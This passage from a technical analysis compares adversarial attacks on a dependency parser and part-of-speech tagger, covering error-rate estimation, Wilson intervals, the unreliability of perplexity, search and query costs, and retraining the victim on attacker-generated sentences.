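The volunteers didn't look for errors in unaltered sentences, but we can use the treebank to estimate the error rate there. The victim parser's UAS on the test set was 95.42%, so it got about 4.6% of heads wrong before any attack. That is about 14 percentage points below the human figure of 18.3%. For whole sentences, the nearest comparison is the stack-pointer parser of Ma and colleagues, which made at least one error in about 39% of ordinary sentences. If the victim parser's rate was similar, the attack raised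 the share of sentences with an error from about 39% to 72%.

The tagger got 2.45% of tags wrong on the ordinary test set, more than the 1.8% that the volunteers found under the gradient attack. Their check therefore gives no evidence that the attack harmed the tagger.

Han and colleagues report that the victim parser differs from BiST on 3.6% of words in unaltered sentences, while Zhang and colleagues report 9.1%. As a result, the attack's effect, measured against BiST, is 19.2 − 3.6 = 15.6 points in the first paper and 19.9 − 9.1 = 10.8 in the second. The rates can't come from the same set of parses. Under the original formula, any word on which A and C differ counts towards the combined rate, so the combined rate for unaltered sentences would have to be at least 9.1%, not 4.6%. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, which could have come from retraining BiST or treating punctuation differently.

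The same subtraction applies to human judgments. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge original reviews and versions altered by nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants disagreed with the dataset's label on 28% of the altered reviews, but also on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

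Counting only sentences that the victim got right before the attack would be more informative. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial example. For a parser, it would separate sentences that the attacker made harder from those that were already hard. The original sentences have treebank trees, so they would need no extra annotation for this check.

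### How much fifty sentences can show

The human sentence-level rate for parsing, 72%, means 36 sentences out of 50. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual margin of error is too narrow for samples this small. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of sentences and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.72 and n = 50, this is

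(0.758 ± 0.130) / 1.077

or 58% to 83%. For the tagger's 52%, the interval is 39% to 65%.

The comparison between attacks is even less certain for parsing. The trained attacker caused an error in 36 sentences and the gradient attack in 32. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 10 points in favour of the gradient attack to 25 points in favour of the trained attacker. A Bayesian calculation described by Bowyer and colleagues, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely, gives about an 80% probability that the trained attacker's rate is higher. For tagging, the counts are 26 and 8, and the interval runs from 18 to 51 points in favour of the trained attacker, so its rate is almost certainly higher.

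An experiment can also be too small to detect a real difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that most human evaluations in language research use too few items or raters to detect small effects. If two attacks had true success rates of 72% and 64%, an experiment with 50 sentences per attack would find a statistically significant difference only about 14% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 530 sentences per attack. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation of generated text covered 100 items. With 100 sentences per attack, the chance would still be only about 23%.

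Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they do detect. With 50 sentences per attack, the observed difference would have to be about 18 points to be significant, more than twice the assumed true difference of 8. Card and colleagues warn that if researchers publish mainly significant results, the literature will overstate the effects.

The word-level rates look more precise because 50 sentences of average length contain about 1,200 words. If each word were independent, the margin around 18.3% would be only about 2.2 points either way. But errors cluster within sentences. If every sentence has m words and the correlation between errors on two words in a sentence is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

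1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 24 words and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.3, and the margin widens to about 4 points. Bowyer and colleagues found that even this kind of adjustment gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters (here, sentences).

A second human check suggests that the wider margin is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had three volunteers judge 50 examples and report that Han and colleagues' attack made the victim parser err on 23.8% of words and in 70% of sentences. The sentence rate is almost the same as in the first check, but the word rate is 5.5 points higher. That gap would be surprising if errors on different words were independent, but much less so if errors cluster. Differences between the two groups of volunteers could also explain it.

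### Fluency and perplexity

An attack that generates nonsense may cause many errors but reveal little about the victim, so both papers also measure fluency. Han and colleagues had people rate sentences from 1 (meaningless and full of errors) to 5 (fluent and free of errors). The table compares these ratings with perplexity, which should be lower for more fluent text.

| Sentences | Perplexity | Human rating |
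|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 156 | 4.64 |
| Parsing, trained attacker | 174 | 3.84 |
| Parsing, gradient attack | 217 | 3.21 |
| Tagging, trained attacker | 143 | 3.88 |
| Tagging, gradient attack | 354 | 3.98 |

Perplexity and the volunteers' ratings rank the sentences in the same order for parsing, but not for tagging. In tagging, the trained attacker's sentences have better perplexity than the newspaper's and far better perplexity than the gradient attack's, but the volunteers rated them well below the newspaper's and slightly below the gradient attack's.

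Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. The word-substitution attack by Zheng and colleagues had a higher perplexity than the trained attacker in their parsing experiment (282 versus 174), but volunteers rated its sentences higher (4.57 versus 4.07). Replacing a common word with a rare one of the same part of speech can make a sentence improbable without making it ungrammatical. The trained attacker's limited vocabulary may also lower its perplexity by excluding rare names.

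Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested perplexity on well-edited Wikipedia text, using a large version of GPT-2. They found three problems:

- Short texts tend to score worse. A sentence about the emperor Nero's popularity had a perplexity of 188 on its own, but joined to the sentence before it, the pair scored 61.
- Repetition improves the score. Repeating the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of every text once cut the average from 412 to 50.
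- Punctuation has a large effect. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280.

A few extreme texts can also shift the average perplexity substantially. When Wang, Deng and colleagues repeated only the last token, perplexity rose in 70% of the texts, yet the average fell from 412 to 235. In the punctuation experiment, the perplexity of the unaltered texts had a standard deviation of about 1,009. If treebank sentences vary as much, the average over 2,416 test sentences has a standard error of about 20 points, which is more than the 18-point difference between the parsing attacker's sentences (174) and the newspaper's (156). Comparing each sentence with its own rewrite would be more precise, and a median would be less sensitive to extremes.

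A newer language model doesn't remove these problems. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) calculated perplexity with OLMo2-13B, a much larger model than GPT-2. Among a handful of examples, a text made of repetitions had one of the lowest scores, and a well-formed sentence that used the word *carrot* in an unusual way had the highest. Perplexity takes little compute and is still useful for finding gibberish during training, but a claim that an attack writes fluent sentences needs human ratings.

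### Whether the meaning survives

Han and colleagues don't report how well their attacker preserves meaning. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers rated its meaning preservation 3.16 out of 5 in both parsing and tagging. Morris and colleagues propose requiring an average of at least 4, where 4 means that the rater agrees the meaning is the same. They advise against asking how "similar" two sentences are, because people may call sentences similar if only a few words differ, even when those words change the meaning.

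The parser's errors still count when the score is low, but the score affects comparisons between attacks, because an attack that can change the meaning has more sentences to choose from. Morris and colleagues showed how much this can matter with TextFooler, which attacks text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms. When they required closer matches in meaning and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

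Neither paper on parsing reports how many sentences were fluent, close in meaning and misparsed at once. That number can't be calculated from the separate averages, because the 36 sentences with errors could include most of the least fluent ones. The volunteers had already rated each sentence for fluency and marked its errors, so Han and colleagues could at least have reported how many sentences were both fluent and misparsed.

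## Comparing the trained attacker with word substitution and search

Han and colleagues compared their attacker only with a gradient attack that stops after one replacement. Three other papers describe stronger attacks on the same biaffine parser. Zheng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both replace a few words and keep the treebank's tree as the correct answer. In *SHARP*, Zhang and colleagues use two reference parsers, as Han and colleagues do, but run a new search for every sentence instead of training an attacker.

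### Word substitution with BERT

The black-box attack by Zheng and colleagues has four steps:

1. Replace each word in turn with a symbol for an unknown word, and record how far the UAS falls.
2. Keep the positions with the largest falls, up to a set share of the sentence.
3. For each of these positions, get up to 50 words from BERT that fit the context, and discard those with a different part of speech.
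4. Parse the sentence with each remaining candidate and keep the one that lowers the UAS most.

The attack never changes pronouns, articles, conjunctions, numerals or punctuation. The sentence about the futures and stock markets has 11 words, counting the full stop, so a 15% limit allows one replacement, such as replacing *stock* with *exchange*.

The white-box version chooses both the position and the replacement with gradients. It starts from a score for how safely the parser prefers the correct tree:

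F(x) = Σ max[s(h, m) − max s(j, m), −ε], summed over all words m

Here h is the correct head of m, j is any other head, and ε is a limit that the attacker sets. Each term is the lead of the correct head over its best rival. In the earlier table for *Casey hugged Kim*, the leads are 10 − 3 = 7 for *Casey*, 8 − 9 = −1 for *hugged* and 9 − 4 = 5 for *Kim*, so F = 11. The lead for *hugged* is negative even though the parser gets the tree right, because the formula ignores the rule against loops. If ε is 2, no term can fall below −2. Once a wrong head leads by two points, widening its lead no longer lowers F, so the attack can lower F only through the other words.

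The importance of word i is the length of the gradient of F with respect to its vector eᵢ:

S(xᵢ) = ‖∂F/∂eᵢ‖₂

The attack takes the most important word, moves its vector a fixed distance in the direction that lowers F, and substitutes whichever of BERT's suggestions with the same part of speech is closest to the new point. The gradient attack that Han and colleagues used as a baseline works the same way but can pick any word in the vocabulary.

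They attacked three versions of the biaffine parser. With 15% of words open to change, the attacks succeeded on these shares of the test sentences:

| Parser's input | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 51% | 77% |
| Words and part-of-speech tags | 44% | 69% |
| Characters | 60% | 64% |

The black-box attack on the version that reads only words changed 2.2 words per sentence on average and lowered the UAS from 95.5% to 88.7%. The white-box attack changed 2.4 words and lowered it to 80.4%. Zheng and colleagues call this version the most vulnerable of the three, but the character version did worse under the black-box attack.

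These rates aren't comparable with Han and colleagues' sentence-level rates. Zheng and colleagues count only new errors and exclude attachments that directly involve a replaced word, whereas Han and colleagues count any error, including those the parser would have made anyway.

Gradients helped most with nouns. When the attack could change only nouns, the white-box version succeeded on 65% of sentences and the black-box version on 24%. For adverbs, the figures were 40% and 37%.

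### Better candidates and stricter filters

Wang and colleagues argue that BERT's suggestions are often poor even when the part of speech matches. In one of their examples, the attack by Zheng and colleagues turned an *Air Force contract* into an *Air America contract*. In another, prisoners who *had spent* 25 years in prison became prisoners who *were spent* 25 years there.

Wang and colleagues therefore added three sources of candidates to BERT: the nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to group synonyms, words that share a basic unit of meaning in a special dictionary, and synonyms from WordNet. A candidate then has to pass four filters:

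- It has the same part of speech as the original word.
- Its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's.
- A grammar checker finds no new error.
- The sentence's perplexity under GPT-2 rises by no more than 20.

The attack tries replacing words in order of importance and keeps a replacement only if it lowers the parser's accuracy. It stops after changing 15% of the words. The table shows the results as Wang and colleagues added the filters one by one.

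| Filters | UAS after attack | Success rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 72.2% | 89% | 326 |
| + similarity | 79.9% | 75% | 287 |
| + grammar | 81.5% | 71% | 255 |
| + perplexity | 89.0% | 44% | 140 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier attack's successes used invalid examples, either ungrammatical sentences or sentences whose correct tree had changed. But the filters also leave fewer substitutions to try. The four sources proposed about 59 candidates per word, counting duplicates, and about 3 survived all the filters. Only 2% of BERT's suggestions survived, compared with 10% of those from the word vectors. An attack with 3 options per word will find fewer errors than one with 59, even if every candidate is valid.

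We can roughly estimate the two effects from the human checks. Annotators found a changed tree in 25% of the sentences from Zheng and colleagues' black-box attack, which relied mainly on the part-of-speech filter, and in 15% of those that passed all four filters. If the same proportions hold among the successful attacks, the rate of successes with an unchanged tree fell from 89% × 0.75 = 67% to 44% × 0.85 = 37%. About 30 of the 45 percentage points lost would then come from sentences that kept their structure. Some of those sentences were probably ungrammatical and so not valid attacks, but nobody checked how many.

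The perplexity filter accounts for 27 of the 45 points lost, but it is a doubtful test of validity because it also penalises rare words. The grammar checker tests validity more directly and lowered success by only 4 points, although two earlier filters had already removed many bad candidates. Wang and colleagues didn't run a control that discarded the same number of candidates at random, which could have separated the effect of removing invalid candidates from the effect of having fewer candidates.

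The stricter attack succeeded on 44% of sentences, compared with 51% for the finished attack by Zheng and colleagues. After the same correction for changed trees, the rates are nearly equal, at 37% and 38%. Annotators compared the two attacks on 100 sentences and found the stricter attack's version more fluent in 80.

### Words unseen in training

Many of the successful replacements were words that did not appear in the parser's training sentences. Wang and colleagues studied this with a biaffine parser that uses GloVe, a fixed list of word vectors learned from a much larger body of text. A word missing from the training sentences may or may not have a GloVe vector. The table gives counts of the replacement words across the test set, where success means a lower labelled attachment score.

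| Parser and attack | Words without a vector | Words unseen in training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 GloVe vectors | 972 | 1,285 | 59.5% |
| 400,000 GloVe vectors | 2 | 906 | 55.3% |
| 400,000 vectors, attack limited to words seen in training | 0 | 0 | 45.5% |

Giving the parser more word vectors left almost no words without a vector but lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 points. Barring unseen words lowered it by another 10 points, though part of that drop may again come from having fewer candidates to choose from. Attacks using only familiar words still broke the parse of nearly half the sentences, so unseen words are only part of the parser's weakness.

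Han and colleagues pretrained their attacker on the treebank's own training sentences, so it has little opportunity to learn words that the victim hasn't seen. The victim's errors are therefore harder to dismiss as the result of unfamiliar words, but the attacker also lacks an easy way to cause them.

### How SHARP searches

Zhang and colleagues drop the restriction to words of the same part of speech. *SHARP* can replace, insert or delete a word at each step, and it tries to maximise

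F(x) = r(x) · s(x, x₀) / f(x)

where x₀ is the original sentence, r is the agreement score plus 2, s is BERTScore and f is perplexity under a language model. Multiplying the terms avoids the choice of weights that makes Han and colleagues' reward hard to interpret. A 10% rise in r has the same effect on F whether the program expresses similarity between trees as a fraction or a percentage, provided the constant changes with it.

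The printed formula may differ from the one used in the experiments. The plotted objective ranges from 0.22 to 0.30 during a search, but the formula gives at most 0.02 with r at its maximum of 3 and a typical perplexity of 157. Dividing by the natural logarithm of the perplexity instead, about 5.1, would give values in the plotted range. A rise in perplexity from 150 to 300 would halve the printed objective but lower the logarithmic version by only 12%, so it is worth checking the released code before reimplementing the attack.

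Zhang and colleagues tried three search methods. Beam search keeps the two best sentences found so far. At each step it picks a type of edit and a word at random, gets candidate words from RoBERTa, and scores the results. The score rises quickly, but the search can get stuck when no single edit improves it.

Metropolis-Hastings sampling can escape because it sometimes accepts a worse sentence. It proposes one random edit, which turns x into x′, and accepts it with probability

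min{1, [F(x′) T(x | x′)] / [F(x) T(x′ | x)]}

T(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and T(x | x′) is the probability of proposing the reverse edit. The second factor corrects for RoBERTa proposing some words more often than others.

Suppose the current sentence is *But stocks kept falling.* and the proposal replaces *kept* with *are*. All the numbers here are invented. At first the three parsers agree, so r = 1. BERTScore is 1 and perplexity is 150. After the edit, only the victim gets one of the five words wrong, counting the full stop, so r = 1 + 2/5 = 1.4. BERTScore falls to 0.95 and perplexity rises to 160. Using the printed formula, the ratio of the objectives is

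(1.4 × 0.95 / 160) / (1 × 1 / 150) = 1.25

If RoBERTa gives *are* a probability of 10% in that position and *kept* 6%, the proposal ratio is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6. The program accepts the edit with probability 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, so it can reject a better sentence. It would always accept an equally good sentence if the new word were less likely than the old one.

The sampler accepts insertions unusually easily. If RoBERTa gives an inserted word a probability of 5%, the proposal ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, because the formula gives the reverse edit, a deletion, a probability of 1, and insertions and deletions are proposed equally often. The program then always accepts the insertion unless the objective falls by more than 95%. Perplexity is an average per word and doesn't penalise length, so the sampler can keep adding words that don't help the attack.

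The third method mixes the other two, mostly sampling at first and moving towards beam search. On 300 development sentences, counting the words on which references B and C agree, sampling alone made the victim differ on 10.0% of words, beam search on 31.7% and the mixture on 32.8%. Zhang and colleagues chose the mixture, but most of the attack's strength comes from beam search. The mixture's lead over beam search is small, and smaller still for tagging (13.1% against 12.8%).

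### What each part of the objective does

Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the objective at a time, again on 300 development sentences.

| Objective | Perplexity | BERTScore | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 188 | 0.92 | 32.8% |
| Without BERTScore | 220 | 0.91 | 33.0% |
| Without perplexity | 673 | 0.92 | 41.2% |
| Without the agreement score | 67 | 0.93 | 3.0% |
| Random edits | 920 | 0.88 | 7.9% |

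BERTScore hardly matters here because each search starts from the original sentence, so it can't produce the "zombie" outputs that the trained attacker needs BERTScore to avoid. Without the agreement score, the search just makes sentences more predictable, and the victim parses them better than randomly edited ones.

The random edits in the last row caused more errors than the trained attacker, which scored 5.6% on the same measure. However, they were applied to a different set of sentences and turned them into near-gibberish.

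The search also exposed some patterns in the victim's errors. The victim correctly parsed *It is widely expected that they will.* but failed when the full stop was missing. It also failed on *What is Santa actually worth?*, edited from *What is Santa Fe worth?*, by attaching *Santa* to *actually*.

Zhang and colleagues tested two patterns. They put 100 full names into the question *What does [name] [surname] like?*, and the victim made errors on all of them. They also added *globally* after the percent sign in 100 treebank sentences, and the victim made errors on about half. Neither test has a control. The first uses a single sentence frame, and the victim might fail on it without the surname too. In the second, the victim may have already made errors on many of the sentences before the edit, since a parser of similar accuracy makes at least one error in about 39% of ordinary sentences.

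### Three attacks on one parser

Zhang and colleagues compared *SHARP* with the trained attacker and the black-box attack of Zheng and colleagues, all against the word-based biaffine parser. The automatic results below use their corrected formula.

| Sentences | Words wrong | Sentences wrong | Perplexity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.7% | 21.0% | 156 | 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2.8% | 30.2% | 282 | 0.94 |
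| Trained attacker | 5.6% | 53.8% | 174 | 0.80 |
| *SHARP* | 32.4% | 100% | 157 | 0.92 |

The next table gives the volunteers' judgments, with fluency and meaning rated out of 5.

| Attack | Words wrong | Sentences wrong | Fluency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 15.3% | 42% | 4.57 | 4.07 |
| Trained attacker | 23.8% | 70% | 4.07 | 3.16 |
| *SHARP* | 38.4% | 93% | 4.21 | 3.65 |

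*SHARP* beats the trained attacker on every measure in both tables. The three success rates also rank in the same order in both, but the gaps between them are very different. *SHARP* is nearly six times as effective as the trained attacker by the automatic word count and 1.6 times as effective by the human count.

One reason is that *SHARP* uses parsers B and C to choose its edits, and the automatic measure then uses the same parsers to evaluate the edited sentence. *SHARP* keeps an edit when B and C agree and the victim differs, so the automatic measure can detect nearly all its successes. The trained attacker learned from the same two parsers but can't check its output against them, so the automatic measure misses more of its successes, and the human ratings are the fairer comparison.

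The automatic measure is also a poor fit for the attack by Zheng and colleagues, which lowers the victim's score against the treebank's tree regardless of whether B and C still parse the sentence well. Of the three attacks, it causes the fewest errors by both kinds of judgment, but its sentences are the most fluent and the closest in meaning to the originals. It is the only one to reach the average meaning score of 4 that Morris and colleagues recommend.

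Its human figures are hard to reconcile, though. If the sentences averaged 24 words, an error rate of 15.3% of words means 3.7 errors per sentence. Only 42% of sentences had an error, so those would average almost nine errors each, which is surprising for an attack that changes about two words. A few long, badly misparsed sentences might explain it.

*SHARP* also did better against the stack-pointer parser, causing errors on 30.8% of words compared with the trained attacker's 13.4%. For tagging, the volunteers' word-level rates were much closer, at 10.4% for *SHARP* and 8.1% for the trained attacker. The sentence-level rates were 89% and 52%, so *SHARP* spread a similar number of errors over many more sentences.

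### Queries and training time

Han and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the victim after training, but Zhang and colleagues say it takes much more computation than *SHARP*. Although they don't report running times, the published settings can be used to estimate roughly how often each attack needs the victim to parse a sentence.

For a 24-word sentence, Zheng and colleagues' black-box attack needs 24 parses to rank the words and up to 50 for each of three replacements, so at most 174 in total. Wang and colleagues' filters leave about 3 candidates per word, so their attack needs roughly 100 parses even if it tries every word. *SHARP* takes 50 steps with two sentences in the beam and five candidates for each, so it needs at most 500 parses, and fewer when it samples. The trained attacker needs about 120,000 parses for training, by the earlier estimate, and none afterwards.

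| Attack | One sentence | 2,416 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, black-box | up to 174 | up to 420,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | about 100 | about 245,000 |
| *SHARP* | up to 500 | up to 1.2 million |
| Trained attacker | 120,000 | 120,000 |

By this count, the trained attacker becomes more efficient than *SHARP* after 240 sentences if every search uses the maximum, or after 480 if searches average half the maximum. Zhang and colleagues' description therefore holds for a small batch but probably not for the whole test set. The count leaves out the experiments needed to choose the trained attacker's settings, which could multiply its computation several times. It also leaves out the language models that the other attacks run for each candidate.

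The trained attacker doesn't need the victim during the attack, but this advantage is limited because training requires querying it, which a service that limits requests would already block. Someone with no access to the victim could run a search against their own parser and hope that the examples transfer. Wang and colleagues tested this with examples made for a biaffine parser with GloVe vectors. The examples succeeded on 55.3% of sentences against that parser, 45.0% against a copy trained from a different random seed, 40.3% against a stack-pointer parser, and 25% to 28% against biaffine parsers with other kinds of word vectors.

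*SHARP* is the better choice for finding as many of a parser's errors as possible in a few hundred sentences. Its results are stronger, and it needs no training run that might fail. The trained attacker makes sense when users are attacking their own parser and have tens of thousands of sentences to rewrite, or when each rewrite has to be immediate. Its sentences need more checking because they are less fluent and stray further from the original meaning.

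Word substitution is better when a reliable correct tree matters more than the number of errors found. But it must start from annotated sentences, while *SHARP* and the trained attacker can work on any text. If the tester also has the parser's parameters, the white-box version of word substitution finds many more errors with about the same number of changed words.

### Newer generators

The trained attacker's poor sentence quality may be due more to its age than to its method. It is an LSTM pretrained on about 40,000 newspaper sentences, whereas its competitors take their words from BERT or RoBERTa, which were pretrained on far more text. Han and colleagues mention that their attacker could use pretrained language models, but neither their paper nor the other three parsing papers tested one as the generator.

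On text classifiers, the trained paraphraser of Roth and colleagues came close to the success rate of a search that used about 20 times as many queries, without a clear loss of quality. Han and colleagues' attacker doesn't manage this on parsers. On film reviews, the paraphraser succeeded 85.5% of the time with 48 queries per review, while a word-substitution attack reached 67.7% with 52. The most thorough search they tested reached 93.9% but needed 976. In their human check on financial news, 59% of the paraphraser's examples kept the original label, compared with 50% of that search's.

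*Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) similarly trains a paraphraser with reinforcement learning to write sentences that a classifier will mislabel. Work on structured outputs has used other methods. In *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023) attacked named entity recognition models, which find names in text, by replacing the words most useful for recognising a name.

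*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Han and colleagues' method. Its victim models receive an image and a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert, and mark the region that answers it. The attack turns the question into a vector with a pretrained autoencoder, uses reinforcement learning to shift the vector, and decodes the result into a paraphrase. The reward rises as the victim's region overlaps less with the correct one. The attack was up to twice as successful as earlier ones, but it learns from scratch for every question, so running it takes as much computation as a search.

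A large language model can also generate attacks without being trained to do so. Wang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Rules*, prompted Qwen3-32B to rewrite questions for models that translate them into database queries. The same model rejected rewrites that would change the correct answer and summarised each failure in a growing list, which guided later attempts. On one benchmark, the attack made three victim models fail on an average of 77% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, compared with 51% when it used a fixed list of weaknesses compiled by experts. It needed five to seven attempts per failure.

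None of these later attacks uses a fine-tuned pretrained generator against a parser or tagger. The most direct test would replace Han and colleagues' LSTM with a paraphraser like Roth and colleagues' and keep the same victim and reference parsers. Sampling several rewrites of each sentence and keeping the one with the best agreement score would show how much of *SHARP*'s lead comes from checking its own output.

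## Retraining the victim on the attacker's sentences

Han and colleagues used the attacker's sentences as extra training data for both victims, the biaffine parser and the tagger. Nobody had annotated these sentences, so reference models B and C supplied the labels. Han and colleagues then measured clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test sentences.

### Selecting and labelling the sentences

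For the parser, the procedure was:

1. Run the trained attacker on the sentences of the training set.
2. Parse each rewritten sentence with A, B and C.
3. Keep the sentence only if B and C return exactly the same tree and A returns a different one.
4. Label it with the tree from B and C.
5. Add the labelled sentences to the original training data and retrain A.

In the earlier example, only A chose the wrong main word for *Many small investors sold their shares*. That sentence would enter the training data with *sold* as its main word.

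Only 2,044 sentences passed, and Han and colleagues used the first 2,000. The training set has 39,832 sentences, according to *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023). If the attacker rewrote each one once, the yield was

2,044 / 39,832 = 5.1%

This is lower than the attack's results on test sentences suggest. By the earlier estimate, about 13% of the rewritten test sentences met the same condition, and that rate would have given about 5,200 examples here. One likely reason is that A had already been trained on the original sentences and made fewer errors on close variants of them.

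Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to the output of *SHARP* and kept about 8,000 sentences, or 20%. On the test set, whenever B and C returned the same tree for a *SHARP* sentence, A returned a different one, so the share kept probably depended almost entirely on how often B and C agreed.

Requiring identical trees favours short sentences. B and C disagreed on nearly 20% of the words that Han and colleagues' attacker wrote. If disagreements were independent, the two parsers would return the same tree for 33% of five-word sentences (0.8⁵) but only 0.5% of 24-word sentences (0.8²⁴). Disagreements cluster, so the real contrast is smaller. Weiss, Alberti and colleagues saw the same bias in *Structured Training for Neural Network Transition-Based Parsing* (2015). Two parsers agreed on 36% of ordinary sentences, and those sentences averaged 15 words, compared with 24 for the whole set.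 *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (2014) corrects for this by resampling the agreed sentences to match the lengths in the treebank. Han and colleagues don't report the lengths of their 2,000 sentences or any such correction.

### The effect on clean accuracy

Han and colleagues compared the attacker's sentences with three other sets of extra training data. One came from the gradient attack, and the other two were ordinary sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, which also supplied the text of the Penn Treebank. B and C provided the trees for these too.

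The table converts the gains into numbers of words using the test set's total of 56,684 tokens, reported in *Establishing Strong Baselines for the New Decade* (2019).

| Added to the training data | UAS | Gain (points) | Extra words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.42% | – | – |
| News sentences: B and C agree, A differs | 95.46% | 0.04 | 23 |
| News sentences: B and C agree | 95.51% | 0.09 | 51 |
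| Gradient attack's sentences | 95.54% | 0.12 | 68 |
| Trained attacker's sentences | 95.63% | 0.21 | 119 |

Retraining on the attacker's sentences gave the largest gain, but that gain was one extra correct head per 20 test sentences. The parser made about 2,600 errors before retraining, and retraining removed just under 5% of them. The token count includes punctuation, which researchers usually leave out of UAS for English. If Han and colleagues left it out, the real word counts are somewhat lower.

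Retraining on *SHARP*'s 8,000 examples raised the parser's UAS from 95.37% to 95.53%, which means it found the correct head for about 91 more words. This gain was no larger than the one from a quarter as many examples, although the two experiments started from slightly different parsers.

For tagging, each team added 1,000 sentences. Accuracy rose from 97.55% to 97.68% with the trained attacker's sentences and to 97.76% with *SHARP*'s. On the usual tagging test set of 129,654 tokens, these gains would be 169 and 272 more correct tags. But Han and colleagues report exactly the same perplexity for the original sentences in both tasks, which suggests that they attacked the tagger on the smaller parsing test set. If they also measured its accuracy there, the gains are only 74 and 119 tags.

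The unretrained parser isn't quite a fair baseline. Han and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of 0.001 but retrained it at 0.0005. For the tagger, they lowered the rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. A lower rate or more training can by itself improve a model, and they don't report retraining on the original data alone. The comparison with news sentences avoids this problem if they retrained the parser the same way each time.

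### What the news sentences control for

Adding any correctly parsed text to the training data might improve a parser, even if the text isn't adversarial. The two sets of news sentences control for this. Each has 2,000 sentences, the same number as the attacker's set.

Retraining on the set where B and C agree shows the value of extra labelled text. It raised UAS by 0.09 points, including any effect of the new learning rate. Using the attacker's sentences instead of ordinary ones added another 0.12 points, which by this comparison is a little over half of the total gain.

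The set on which A also differs is a closer match to the attacker's sentences, because Han and colleagues selected both by the same rule. Retraining on it raised UAS by only 0.04 points, so finding sentences on which A disagrees with the references isn't enough to produce the full gain.

This set should contain the errors that A most needs to correct, but it did no better than ordinary agreed sentences. One possible reason is that the rule also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose B and C agree on 1,000 news sentences, and their shared tree is right for 800 and wrong for 200. If A errs on 10% of the 800 and differs from the shared tree on half of the 200, the rule keeps 80 sentences with correct labels and 100 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 20% to 56%.

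An effective attack lowers the share of wrong labels. If A errs on half of the 800 sentences that B and C parse correctly, the rule keeps 400 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, so only 20% are wrong. These numbers are invented, and B and C probably share more errors on the attacker's strange sentences than on news. But the example shows how the same selection rule can produce much better training data from one source than from another.

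The controls don't show that the attack itself caused the improvement, because the attacker's sentences are also variants of treebank sentences, with a similar vocabulary, while the news sentences are entirely new. Rewriting training sentences in almost any way might help. The gradient attack's sentences, which are variants of existing ones too, raised UAS by 0.12 points, more than either set of news sentences. A better control would be the attacker's output before reinforcement learning, filtered by the same rule.

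### Tri-training

Tri-training is an established method that uses the agreement of two models to label text for a third. Wagner and Foster (2021), in *Revisiting Tri-training of Dependency Parsers*, trace it to a 2005 paper by Zhou and Li. In the full method, each of the three models is trained in turn on sentences that the other two label identically. A later variant uses only those sentences on which the third model disagrees with the other two, and Han and colleagues used this rule. Their procedure is therefore one round of tri-training in which the victim is the only model retrained, except that the attacker supplies the sentences.

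Tri-training normally uses far more text than Han and colleagues' controls did. Weiss and colleagues added 10 million words of text on whose parses other parsers agreed, which raised their parser's UAS from 93.99% to 94.26%. At 15 words per sentence, that is about 670,000 sentences, more than 300 times as many as in the controls. The gain of 0.27 points was slightly larger than the 0.21 from the attacker's sentences, but Weiss and colleagues' parser also had more errors left to correct.

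Han and colleagues' comparison shows that an attacker's sentence can help a parser more than a news sentence, but news sentences are much easier to obtain, since anyone with two reference parsers can label more of them without training an attacker. The practical question for clean accuracy, which Han and colleagues didn't test, is whether 2,000 adversarial sentences still help a parser already trained on several hundred thousand ordinary ones.

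Pretrained language models also reduce the benefit of tri-training. Wagner and Foster trained an English parser on only 1,226 annotated sentences, then added automatically parsed text, which raised its labelled attachment score from 76.6% to 79.3%. When the parser also used vectors from multilingual BERT, it scored 85.7% without tri-training and 86.0% with it. Han and colleagues' victim uses older, fixed word vectors, so their 0.21-point gain might also shrink on a modern parser.

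### What the significance tests establish

A neural parser's accuracy varies slightly with the random seed used in training. Ma and colleagues trained the biaffine parser five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.06 points in UAS, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.085 points (0.06 × √2). The gain of 0.21 is about 2.5 times that, but the gains from the news sentences and the gradient attack could easily be due to chance.

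Han and colleagues therefore retrained the parser with five seeds on the attacker's sentences and on each set of news sentences. They compared the averages with Student's t-test:

| Comparison with the attacker's sentences | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences: B and C agree | 2.77 | 0.024 |
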